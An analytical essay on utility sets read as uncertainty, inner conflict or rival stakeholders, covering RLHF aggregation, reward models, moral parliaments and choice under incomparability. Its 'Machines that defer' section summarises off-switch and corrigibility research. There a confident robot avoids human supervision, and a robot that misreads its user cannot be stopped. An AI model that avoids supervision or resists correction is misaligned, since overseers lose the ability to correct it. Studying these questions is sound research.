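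A learned type may also combine people who want the same thing for different reasons, or describe a compromise that no individual holds, so it isn't necessarily a stakeholder. Personalization helps only when each person can have a different result, as when a chatbot writes long summaries for one user and short ones for another. Ruth and Tom can't each have a different result because they have only one plot.

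### Incentives to misreport

Stakeholders who share one result may have reason to exaggerate their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. They show that existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic annotator can ruin the result for everyone. In their example, an annotator pulls the system away from what the others want by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

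With k annotators, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must in effect follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. A partial remedy is to estimate each person's function separately, take the median weight on each feature, and choose cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. If three people weight a feature at 2, 3 and 10, the third can claim 100 without changing the median, but the mean would rise from 5 to 35. Under some extra assumptions, this median method approaches the best result as the numbers of people and answers grow, and people have little to gain from lying.

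Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof when people answer each question the same way every time. Someone who already chooses A every time has no way to exaggerate. But a person who would honestly choose A six times in ten can give A more weight by choosing it every time. Since real annotators are inconsistent, the finding offers limited reassurance.

The incentive to misreport preferences largely disappears when the assistant serves only one person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon show that someone whose assistant aims only to satisfy their preferences does best to report them honestly, at least when their answers contain no random error. If the learner applied that result to Ruth and Tom as if they were one conflicted person, it would rely far too heavily on their answers being honest.

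### Learning one function that is still unknown

On the uncertainty reading, the learner starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it as answers arrive. In another demonstration, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon simulate a person with a single utility function and give the learner only pairwise preferences. They compare the learner's distribution after 8 preferences with the one after 30. After 30, the distribution's average gives the same preferences as the true function. The function's exact values remain unknown, because any rescaling that preserves the order fits the preferences equally well.

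Priya could learn about her aunt's wishes in the same way. Suppose the aunt favors either the charity or Dev, Priya considers the two equally likely, and the aunt answers in line with her view 80 percent of the time. Each answer for the charity multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After three such answers in a row, the odds are 64 to 1, and Priya can be more than 98 percent sure that her aunt favors the charity.

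This goes badly wrong if the aunt is torn. Suppose she chooses the charity in 60 of 100 answers and Dev in the other 40. The charity is ahead by 20, so the odds that she favors it are 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Priya would be almost certain that her aunt has a settled preference for the charity when she doesn't. She could catch the error by checking whether either hypothesis fits the answers, because someone who favored the charity should have chosen it about 80 times, and 60 is five standard deviations below that.

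Comparisons are less useful for learning credences in moral theories. Like Dev's choices between menus, Priya's choices can't separate how likely she thinks each theory is from how much is at stake under it. An observer would have to ask for her credences, or ask what she would want if each theory were true. Even a complete record of her credences would show only what she believes. A million people's choices between charities and brothers would be at most indirect evidence of whether T₂ is true.

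Some newer reward models give each reply a range of scores, but the range doesn't always represent uncertainty about a single correct score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns each reply a probability distribution over ratings, and treats its spread as a sign of both the model's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. If half the annotators rate a reply 1 and the other half rate it 9, the spread could look the same as for a reply the model knows little about. The two cases should be handled differently, because more ratings could resolve the model's uncertainty but not the annotators' disagreement.

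Comparisons alone may not reveal the size of the spread. If the scores of two replies are independent and normally distributed, the chance that the first wins depends only on the gap between their means divided by the standard deviation of the difference. A gap of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 gives roughly a 60/40 split, as does a gap of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this by adding labels for whether each reply is good enough to pass two fixed thresholds. These labels set the scale, but we still need to know which annotator made each judgment to tell whether the spread lies within people or between them.

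### What more data changes

More answers make an estimate of any quantity more precise. With 100 independent answers split 60/40, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0 to 0.8. With 10,000 answers split the same way, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45. The larger sample makes the reward model's estimate of 0.41 much more precise, but 40 percent of the answers still favor B.

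For the job seeker, extra questions should locate the edges of the conflict. The job seeker ranks a lottery between A and B at least as high as the office job when the chance of A is from 0.4 to 0.6. If an observer knows only that this holds at 0.5, the lower edge could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Each well-chosen question halves that range, so five accurate answers locate the edge to within 0.016. But the lottery and the office job are still incomparable at a chance of 0.3, even though the observer now knows more precisely where the conflict ends.

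Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon separate the learner's uncertainty from the person's incomplete preferences in their reply to critics who think AI systems should reason with sets of probabilities. A learner can have an ordinary probability distribution over utility sets. As data accumulate, the distribution may concentrate on one set, and that set may contain two utility functions that rank options differently.

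With stakeholders, asking Ruth and Tom more questions sharpens the estimates of their two functions, while asking Mei as well may add a third function. Under the unanimity rule, a third function can leave more options unranked but never fewer. *PrefMoE* (2026) provides some evidence that the number of people also matters for learning. It tests a reward model made of several specialized parts against one with a single shared part, on simulated control tasks with the total number of comparisons held fixed. The two models performed about equally well with 10 annotators, but the specialized model did substantially better with 100.

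Whether a set shrinks with data is therefore a useful but imperfect clue to what its members represent. Uncertainty can persist because the questions are uninformative, as when a worker's choice of hours fits many different tastes. A conflict can also end while the data is being collected. If the job seeker decides halfway through that family matters more, the learner should give priority to the later answers instead of averaging all of them.

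## What should be chosen under each reading?

Options A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4) are all maximal, so someone who knows only the utility set can't eliminate any of them. Other decision rules can eliminate some, but they require information that isn't in the set.

| Rule | Choice among A, B and C | Reading that best supports it | What the rule adds to the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any of the three | Any | Nothing |
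| E-admissibility | A or B | Conflict | Which weightings are possible resolutions |
| Expected value | A if the credence in u₁ is above 0.5, B if it is below | Uncertainty | Credences and a common scale |
| Weighted sum | A if u₁ has more weight, B if u₂ has | Stakeholder | Each person's weight and a common scale |
| Maximin | C | Stakeholder | Comparable levels of utility |
| Nash bargaining, with fallbacks of 0 | C | Stakeholder | What each person gets without a deal |

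E-admissibility, expected value and the weighted sum all use weighted averages of u₁ and u₂, and C never comes first on any such average. The readings differ in what determines w, the weight on u₁. Priya's w depends on her credence in T₁, so a good moral argument could change it. Ruth's w reflects her claim on the plot, which no argument about the merits of workshops would change. The job seeker has no single w, so Levi's rule allows any option that comes first at some permissible weight.

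Maximin and Nash bargaining would select C even if it scored only 1 by each function, because A and B each score 0 by one of the functions. Priya, with a credence of 0.7 in T₁, would choose C only if it scored at least 7 by both theories. Giving so much weight to the lowest score makes most sense when the functions belong to people, because Tom would have to live with an option he scores at 0. If T₂ is false, the zero it gives to selling the house harms nobody. The job seeker would really miss the evenings at home and might use maximin to resolve the conflict for that reason, but the conflict doesn't require it.

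Someone who is uncertain and has no credences might also want a cautious rule. A common one is minimax regret, which finds how far each option falls short of the best option under each utility function and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. This rule needs no credences, but it does need a common scale, because rescaling one function can change the choice. A and B can each fall short by 10 and C by only 6, so the rule picks C. If we triple u₂, the largest shortfalls become 30 for A, 10 for B and 18 for C, and the rule picks B.

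If a coin flip between A and B is available, C is no longer maximal, because every utility function in the set ranks the flip above it. Nash bargaining and maximin, applied to expected scores, both choose the flip. But only Ruth and Tom gain something from it, because it gives each neighbour a chance, which neither A nor B does. If the utility functions are rival hypotheses, the flip is never worth more than the better of A and B, and the job seeker may just as well pick a job.

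### What is it worth to ask?

Suppose that u₁ and u₂ are equally likely hypotheses on a common scale. Choosing now has an expected value of 5. Someone who first learned which function was correct would choose A if it was u₁ and B if it was u₂, and would score 10 either way. Learning which function is correct before choosing is therefore worth 5 points.

If the credence in u₁ is p, the answer is worth 10 − max(10p, 10 − 10p) points, which is ten times the smaller of p and 1 − p. That is 3 points when p is 0.7 and 0.1 points when p is 0.99.

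Less reliable answers are worth less. If an adviser is right 80 percent of the time and the two hypotheses are equally likely, following the advice has an expected value of 8, which is 3 more than without it. If p is already 0.9, the same adviser adds nothing, because hearing that u₂ is correct would only lower p to about 0.69, and A would still be the better choice.

None of these figures applies if the job seeker is simply torn, because there is no correct function to learn. A question may still help by prompting a decision. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that people can often form a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new. The value of this is hard to quantify, though. If the job seeker settles on interesting work and takes the research post, they score 10 by u₁, but they would have got the same job by picking it while undecided. The gain is a settled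 view, which may help with later choices.

A question that prompts a decision can also push the person toward one answer. Asking the job seeker how often they want to eat dinner with their children is likely to favor the part-time job. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) treats settling one's own incomplete preferences as part of autonomy, and argues that a nudge can impose a preference on someone who has not formed one. This concern seems serious on the conflict reading, but it is less serious when the question only helps a person remember a settled preference.

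If the members are people, asking one of them doesn't settle the others' claims. Ruth will say the workshop is better and Tom will say the orchard is, and both will be telling the truth. A planner who knew both utility functions perfectly would still have to choose between 10 points for Ruth and 10 for Tom. It would be more useful to ask, for example, who paid for the land, or whether Tom would accept the workshop if Ruth gave him part of her garden.

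### Machines that defer

Some AI researchers hope to use the value of asking to keep machines under human control. They study assistance games, in which a person and a machine both work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot has an incentive to wait if the person is somewhat rational and the robot is unsure what the person wants.

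For example, suppose a machine can accept the research post on someone's behalf. Accepting is worth 10 if the person wants the post and −10 if they don't, and the machine thinks these are equally likely. Accepting therefore has an expected value of 0, the same as switching off. Letting the person decide is worth 5, because they will accept the post if they want it and switch the machine off if they don't. If the person makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, letting them decide is still worth 3.

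But if the machine is 90 percent sure that the person wants the post, accepting is worth 8 and deferring to this error-prone person is worth only 7, so the machine will accept without asking. For a similar game in which communicating lowers the payoff, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty will always avoid supervision, even by a perfectly rational person.

Uncertainty isn't always enough, because the machine also has to understand what the person is telling it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only correct move for the first shape, but one of two correct moves for the second. The person wants the first shape and places a block there. A robot that assumes people pick a correct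 move at random treats this as only two-to-one evidence for the first shape. If it started out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, it still thinks the second more likely and finishes building it, and no move by the person can stop it.

The proposed remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. It immediately infers that the person wants the first shape, because someone who wanted the second would have placed the block on top. This works well for a person with a definite goal, but the robot could badly misread the job seeker, since it would treat any step toward one job as a deliberate signal of a preference they don't have.

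Benavoli and colleagues extend their game to a person with two utility functions who can answer that the options are incomparable. They prove that no other action beats deferring to the person, provided the person is rational. This makes deferring maximal, but not necessarily better than every other action. If the machine already has both of the job seeker's utility functions, accepting the research post may be maximal too, and deferring has no value as a way of learning. Its designers would have to build in a separate reason to defer, which is that the choice belongs to the job seeker.

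Deferring also favors the status quo, because in the model the person keeps it unless the machine's proposal is better. A job seeker who already worked in the office would therefore stay there when offered the research post.

With several people, it isn't clear whom the machine should defer to. If the machine gives Ruth the off switch, she can use it to stop the orchard. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that serves several people with different payoffs, and note that strategic behaviour may make those payoffs hard to learn. In one version, the people act first and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. People can then mislead the robot only by choosing something worse for themselves. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), finds that people reveal their preferences honestly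 through their work if they earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. That would help the robot learn what Ruth and Tom each want, but not how to compare their payoffs when it adds them up.

### Hare's sweetening case

The rules above mostly judge a lottery by its average score on each function. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a case that challenges this approach. Someone has no preference between two items, and still has none when either is slightly improved, or "sweetened". Let B+ be a sweetened version of B that scores (1, 11), just as A+ scores (11, 1). The person must choose between two prospects that depend on the same fair coin.

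| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | A+ (11, 1) | B+ (1, 11) | (6, 6) |
| Plain | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) | (5, 5) |

The sweetened prospect has the higher expected score by both functions, so the unanimity rule ranks it first. But the person will get A+ instead of B if the coin lands heads, and B+ instead of A if it lands tails. Both pairs are incomparable, so they know in advance that they won't prefer what the sweetened prospect gave them to what the alternative would have given.

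One argument for choosing the sweetened prospect starts by swapping the plain prospect's outcomes, so that it gives A on heads and B on tails. The coin is fair, so the swap shouldn't matter. The sweetened prospect now gives a better outcome than the plain one whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the person should clearly choose it.

The opposing argument is that we may defer to what our better-informed selves would think, and someone who knew how the coin had landed would not prefer the sweetened prospect. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that we can't always defer in this way. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. They know that, once they learn the result, they will think not betting was worse than one of the bets. It may still be irrational to bet, because they don't yet know which bet that is.

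Francis and Gustafsson also argue that the considerations behind a person's preferences, such as money or fulfilment, matter, and not only the overall ranking of outcomes. The sweetened prospect offers the job seeker 11 more points of interesting work and 9 fewer of family time on heads, and the reverse on tails, so on average it offers more of both.

Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, raises another objection to judging prospects one coin result at a time. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks, and values each additional marble as much as the last, and likewise each additional matchstick. In one gamble she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the other she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The first leaves her no better off on average, while the second gains her one marble on average. It would be very odd not to prefer the second. Yet Mira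 may be unable to rank the two gambles' results on heads, or their results on tails.

These arguments favor the sweetened prospect on all three readings. Priya would score one point more on average whichever theory was true. Ruth and Tom would each expect 6 points instead of 5. If the coin lands heads, Tom gets 1 point instead of the 10 that the plain prospect would have given him. He may well be disappointed, but he had wanted to take the gamble.

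### Negative dominance

The coin flip between A and B raises a harder problem. Lederman's principle of negative dominance holds that someone should prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This allows them to choose the sweetened prospect, because A+ is better than A. But the unanimity rule requires them to prefer the flip to C, which the principle forbids because neither A nor B is better than C.

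Lederman supports the principle with an example that has the same structure. Mira is offered four matchsticks for two of her marbles, or four marbles for two of her matchsticks, and can't rank either trade against keeping what she has. Someone then offers to decide by coin toss which trade she makes. If Mira doesn't value gambling for its own sake, and prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, it is hard to see why she should prefer the coin toss.

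But there is a strong argument that she should. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that when only one of the two items is at stake, Mira considers a gamble exactly as good as its average result. The second is independence, the axiom that mixing the same thing into two lotteries doesn't change their ranking. Each result can be written as a pair, with the change in matchsticks first and the change in marbles second.

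1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to Mira as keeping what she has. So is an even chance of gaining or losing four marbles.
2. By independence, a roll of a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is also as good as keeping what she has.
3. Add four marbles to the second result and four matchsticks to the last. The die now gives (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4), and Mira prefers it to what she has.
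4. The results (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so an even chance of them is as good as their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
5. The improved die is therefore as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which are the two trades. So Mira must prefer the toss to what she has.

So Mira can keep negative dominance only if she gives up independence, which the theorem behind utility sets relies on. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) proves that a fairly strong alternative theory is consistent. Under this theory, a lottery is worth its average when the person can rank all its outcomes against one another, but not always when some are incomparable. Someone who followed it would choose the sweetened prospect and could still refuse to swap C for the flip. Lederman has doubts about both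 this theory and independence.

The force of negative dominance depends a good deal on the reading, and it is weak if the functions are rival hypotheses. A is better than C if u₁ is correct, and B is better than C if u₂ is correct. The flip therefore offers an even chance of gaining 6 points or losing 4, whichever function is correct. One of its outcomes is definitely better than C, but the person doesn't know which.

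Something similar holds if, as Williams believes, there is no fact about the exact weights. For such views, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suggest a weaker principle in *Share the Sugar*, on which one lottery can be better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first beats some outcome of the second. The flip passes this test against C, because at every weight either A or B scores at least 5.

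For Ruth and Tom, negative dominance would forbid the group from preferring the flip to the parking space, though both neighbours prefer it. Tarsney and colleagues show that the principle also conflicts with a very modest requirement to respect people's prospects. In their example, an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly improved. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. Each person's prospects are better in the second lottery, yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first.

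They present this mainly as an argument that lives can't be incomparable, but say that anyone who disagrees would most naturally give up negative dominance. That seems right for Ruth and Tom. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself might prefer the parking space, but that reason would apply even if every outcome were comparable.

Still, what is better for each person isn't always a safe guide when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery over larger and larger groups in which anyone who comes to exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life, yet bad lives are certain to outnumber good ones by one. If all the good and bad lives are swapped, each person has only a one-third chance of a good life, but good lives are certain to outnumber bad ones by one.

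Negative dominance is most compelling for a single person with conflicting values. Ruth and Tom's wish to take the gamble is a reason to let them, but there is no such reason when the conflict is between values like interesting work and family time, because values don't have wishes. Lederman makes a similar point about abstract dimensions of value. One reply, from Levi's theory, is that C was already inadmissible when all three jobs were on offer, so preferring the coin flip to C is less surprising. Lederman finds this reply implausible because the same theory permits choosing C when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is B.

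Francis and Gustafsson have a more persuasive reply. They imagine a choice between a salary of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and an even chance of either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the definite offer is better on both counts. Someone who values money and vacation linearly could sensibly prefer the definite offer, even if they can't rank it against either of the other packages. Negative dominance rules out that preference. This is a good reason to reject the principle for people who are willing to judge a gamble by its average on each value. Someone who doesn't judge gambles this way could still refuse to swap C for the coin flip.

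### The cost of the wrong reading

If ninety villagers want the workshop and ten want the orchard, a planner may treat the ten as mistaken and act as if there were a 90 percent chance that the workshop is better for everyone. On that view, building the workshop probably costs nothing. In fact it certainly costs ten people the thing they wanted. The harm grows if the planner makes many such decisions, because ignoring a false hypothesis every time does no damage, while ignoring the same ten people every time means that they always lose. More data may make things worse. As the planner becomes surer that the majority is right, there seems less and less reason to ask the others what they would accept instead. (The opposite mistake is to build an orchard for ten people who misread the question.)

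If an assistant averages the job seeker's conflicting values, its recommendation depends on a weight they never chose. With equal weights, the improved research post scores 6 and the part-time job 5. If the weight on interesting work falls to 0.44, the research post scores 5.4 and the part-time job 5.6, so the assistant recommends the part-time job instead. Reporting only the top-scoring option hides this from the job seeker, the one person who could decide what the weight should be.

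Wang describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, which commonly choose a path by combining safety, comfort, progress and other aims into one cost. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible judgement about who should bear which risks. By contrast, when Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers, they identified those that did worse than another policy on every measure and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But listing the trade-offs doesn't fully solve the problem. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both appear on such a list, because each is better in some respect, but nobody finds that choice hard.

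If the job seeker's assistant assumes that they have a hidden preference, it may waste a lot of time looking for it. Suppose it expects 80 percent of their answers to be correct and keeps asking until it is 99 percent sure, which happens when one job is four answers ahead. This would take about seven questions on average for someone with a real preference. It would take an average of sixteen for someone who is torn and answers at random, and the assistant would then make the same mistake as Priya would about a torn aunt. An assistant that noticed the poor fit might still assume that there was a preference to find, and keep looking for better questions until after Friday, when all three employers had hired someone else.

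## Can one reading be reduced to another, or several be combined?

Economists who study consumer demand often treat a family as a single consumer, although its members may want different things. If a family can count as one agent, so can the neighbours Ruth and Tom, and the conflict reading might then cover the stakeholder reading. Ruth and Tom would be one agent torn between a workshop and an orchard, much as the job seeker is torn between two jobs.

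### One standard for persons and groups

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, gives the best argument for a single theory. He counts something as an agent if we can ascribe choices, beliefs and values to it and sensibly criticise them by standards of rationality. A firm or a parliament can meet this test. The economist James Buchanan had objected that if a group had values, we could judge its rationality only by those values, not by its members'. Levi replies that a government, like a person, can aim to promote the interests of others. He also argues that a group's choice is no less real for consisting of things its members do, just as a person's choice is no less real for consisting of events in the brain.

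Levi's second claim is that agents of either kind can choose rationally before they have resolved their conflicts. One of his examples comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who reported that prudent people tend to prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also tend to prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function makes both choices strictly better than the alternatives. For the first choice to be better, going from nothing to $1 million must add more than ten times as much utility as going from $1 million to $5 million, and for the second it must add less than ten times as much.

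Levi suggests that these people may not have settled whether the ratio is above or below ten. Both options are then admissible in each case, and people can choose between them by comparing the worst results. That favors the certain million in the first case. In the second, both options could yield nothing, so they compare the next worst results and choose the chance of $5 million.

Levi thinks the same tolerance helps with Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible list of individual rankings into a complete social ranking if it respects unanimity, ranks each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and doesn't simply adopt one person's ranking. Levi thinks these conditions rule out every way of resolving the conflict between citizens, and that Arrow gets a contradiction by requiring society to resolve it anyway. A society that can leave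 options unranked avoids the contradiction. But Levi doesn't want to leave every conflict open, since he thinks society can sometimes compare people's welfare.

The convex hull of the members' utility functions is a natural model of a neutral group agent. It contains every weighted average of Ruth's and Tom's functions, so it favors neither of them, and tripling Tom's scores doesn't change its rankings. Danan and colleagues extend their version of Harsanyi's theorem to infinitely many people by replacing the society with one artificial person whose utility set is the convex hull of everyone's functions.

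Under Levi's rule for choice, this agent may pick either the workshop with the bench or the orchard, but not the parking space. Suppose the neighbours face a similar choice every year for ten years, and each choice gives one of them 10 points and the other none. The group agent may favor Ruth all ten times, for a total of 100 to 0. Taking turns, which gives them 50 each, is also admissible, but the rule does not favor it.

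The job seeker could put interesting work first for ten years without wronging anyone, but if Ruth got her way for ten years, Tom would have reason to complain. Philosophers call this difference the separateness of persons. One person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss in the way that a person's later gain might make up for their own earlier loss. Levi could use security as a further criterion, which would favor taking turns. But this would require comparing the neighbours' levels of utility, and it would treat Tom's main complaint as a tie-breaker.

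Treating the neighbours as one agent also assumes that the choice belongs to the group. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their phone to block nude images. If the phone followed the average view of all users, it would override this person on a matter that should be theirs to decide. Baum and Slavkovik also argue that combining people's judgements can't replace working out how values or moral theories compare, because someone still has to decide who has standing and how to count them.

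People can also misreport what they want, which a value such as family time can't do. Suppose the plot is already a parking space, which gives each neighbour 4 points, and will stay one unless both prefer a change. A greenhouse would give each of them 6, and a vegetable garden would give Ruth 5 and Tom 8. If Tom pretends to hate greenhouses, the garden is the only change left. This lie about his ranking works, but exaggerating how much he likes the garden would gain him nothing, because the hull doesn't depend on the scale of his scores.

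Levi's theory allows for these differences. He says agency is only one morally relevant trait among many, since a person in a coma matters morally without being an agent, and a firm is an agent but doesn't deserve the same respect as a person. We could therefore hold the neighbours to his standards of rational choice, but we would need a separate account of what they owe each other.

### A parliament of theories

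Conversely, the moral parliament treats moral theories as if they were people. In Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's version, each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. Priya's parliament would have 70 delegates for the impartial theory, T₁, and 30 for the family-centered theory, T₂. The delegates can trade votes. They act as if a proposal's chance of passing equals its share of the vote, though the proposal with the most votes always wins.

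Suppose Priya must decide about both the house and her holiday. Volunteering would score 2 on T₁ and 0 on T₂, and visiting her father would score 0 on T₁ and 8 on T₂. If all the delegates vote for their own theory's favorite option, T₁'s delegates will win both votes. But they think they have only a 70 percent chance of winning each vote, so they expect 8.4 points, while T₂'s delegates expect 5.4. If T₂'s delegates agree to sell the house and T₁'s agree to the visit, the totals are 10 points on T₁ and 8 on T₂. Both sides accept because each does better than it expected, so Priya sells the house and visits her father.

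Like bargaining, this has the advantage of giving each theory most influence where it has most at stake, without putting the theories on a common scale. Splitting T₁ into four similar versions would make little difference, because their delegates would mostly vote together. The pretend lottery also avoids the main drawback of a real one, which would have lowered Priya's chance of doing what the true theory recommends. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favor a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems and suggest ways to develop and test it.

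However, unlike in a deal between people, T₂'s 8 points benefit no one if T₂ is false. Priya's reason to honor the deal must be that it is a good hedge, since she gives up 2 points if T₁ is true to gain 8 if T₂ is true. On the original scales it is, because 0.3 × 8 is more than 0.7 × 2. But if a point on T₂ were worth only half a point on T₁, the deal would be a poor hedge, and the delegates would still make it. So Priya needs a common scale to know whether the parliament's decision is good, even though the delegates can reach it without one.

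Some theories also leave their delegates nothing to trade. For example, a delegate for a theory that forbids all lying can't vote for a lie in return for help with something else.

### Turning impossibility into uncertainty

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on the uncertainty reading to deal with conflicting objectives. Theorems in ethics show that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy several plausible constraints at once. He therefore argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives, and works out how much uncertainty the theorems imply.

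The dispute about the novel illustrates his two results. Each neighbour has a right to decide whether to read it, but both would rather Tom read it than Ruth, and the three resulting rankings form a cycle.

One way to be uncertain is to leave some pairs unranked. We must then leave at least two of the three rankings open. If we accepted both rights, for example, transitivity would put "Ruth reads it" above "Tom reads it", which would reverse the neighbours' shared preference instead of leaving it open.

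The other way is to spread probability over complete rankings. Each complete ranking breaks at least one of the three constraints, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1. At least one constraint is therefore broken with probability 1/3 or more. With n constraints in a cycle, the bound is 1/n.

This would stop a machine from pursuing one ranking as if nothing counted against it. But ordinary uncertainty can end when someone finds the answer, and here no complete ranking satisfies every constraint. A machine that became certain of one ranking would therefore break at least one constraint. More data could change which constraint it breaks, or lead us to conclude that one of the constraints was wrong, but it couldn't make them compatible.

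Eckersley also describes people as "torn" between objectives, which seems a better description than "uncertain". He points out that a moral parliament has the same problem, since any complete ranking it adopted would also break a constraint. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers of language models keep disagreement visible when they represent human preferences. Developers can do this without describing the disagreement as uncertainty.

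### Credences as shares of the population

Some AI researchers use moral credences to combine the views of different groups. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses a theory's credence to represent the share of people who endorse it. If half the population favors a utilitarian evaluation and half favors one based on moral rules, each theory gets a credence of 0.5. The robot then maximizes expected choiceworthiness.

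This keeps each group's influence in proportion to its size, but it hides how people's views are distributed. A 60 percent share for T₁ could mean that six people in ten are certain of it and the other four reject it, or that all ten have a credence of 0.6. A good argument might persuade everyone if all ten are unsure, but if they are split, four people would be living under a theory they reject, however good the other six found the argument.

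Szabo and Modgil argue that a theory's credence should depend on the circumstances. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The robot can save either the left room, which contains scarce insulin, or the right room, which contains an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism favors the insulin, but the robot has little time or computing power to predict whether the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce utilitarianism's credence when the robot evaluates the left room, in one version from 0.6 to about 0.13. They leave it at 0.6 for the right room, where the consequences are clear.

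They prove that a robot that adjusts credences like this can reject the option that every theory ranks highest. In their example, ordinary utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A "two-level" version, which normally follows rules, scores them 4 and 3. The robot's credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The weighted scores are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so the robot goes right even though both theories score the left room higher.

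Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil argue that the robot's choice is not necessarily a mistake either.

It seems better to correct the prediction than to reduce the credence. If the blockade may soon end, the insulin will probably save fewer lives, so the left room should score lower under utilitarianism. The theories might then agree on the right room, and the robot would not have to overrule a unanimous verdict. The distinction matters even more when credences stand for people, because the robot's slow processor is a reason to distrust its forecasts, not to give people who care about consequences a smaller say.

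### Would subagents make a deal?

Sequences of choices provide a further test of the comparisons between people, values and theories, which have so far mostly concerned single choices. Over a sequence, people can agree to give something up now in return for something later. In 2019, the AI researcher John Wentworth proposed modelling an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a trade only if every member prefers it. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argued that this committee would have good reason to change how it works.

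In their example, John and David share pizzas. John scores mushroom 2, anchovy 1 and pepperoni 3, while David scores them 1, 3 and 2. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each.

Suppose half of John and David's evenings start with a mushroom pizza and an offer to swap it for anchovy. The other half start with anchovy and an offer to swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If each gives up his veto, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. John's average utility rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

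The deal may need some randomness. If the second kind of evening were three times as common as the first, David would lose by always giving up his veto. He could instead give it up with probability one third. They would then eat anchovy as often as before, pepperoni would again replace mushroom, and both would gain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that whenever preferences have gaps like these, such a deal is available, and that a committee will keep making deals until it acts like a single utility maximizer. A broker could charge for arranging them. They saw this as a problem for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal that incomplete preferences could help make AI systems willing to be shut down.

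In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replied that the shortsighted veto is at fault. He proposed a different rule, which he calls Caprice. Under it, an agent may follow any sequence of trades unless another available sequence gives a result that is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. Suppose the job seeker has the research post (A) and can swap it for the part-time job (B), then swap that for the improved research post (A+). Caprice rules out staying with A, since A+ is better by both functions. The job seeker can follow the rule without ranking A against B.

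Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley responded that they can still assign probabilities. Suppose the job seeker thinks there is an even chance that taking B will lead to an offer of A+, which they would accept. Taking B then has an expected score of 5.5 by each function. A scores 10 by one function and 0 by the other, so it is incomparable with taking B, and the job seeker can choose either.

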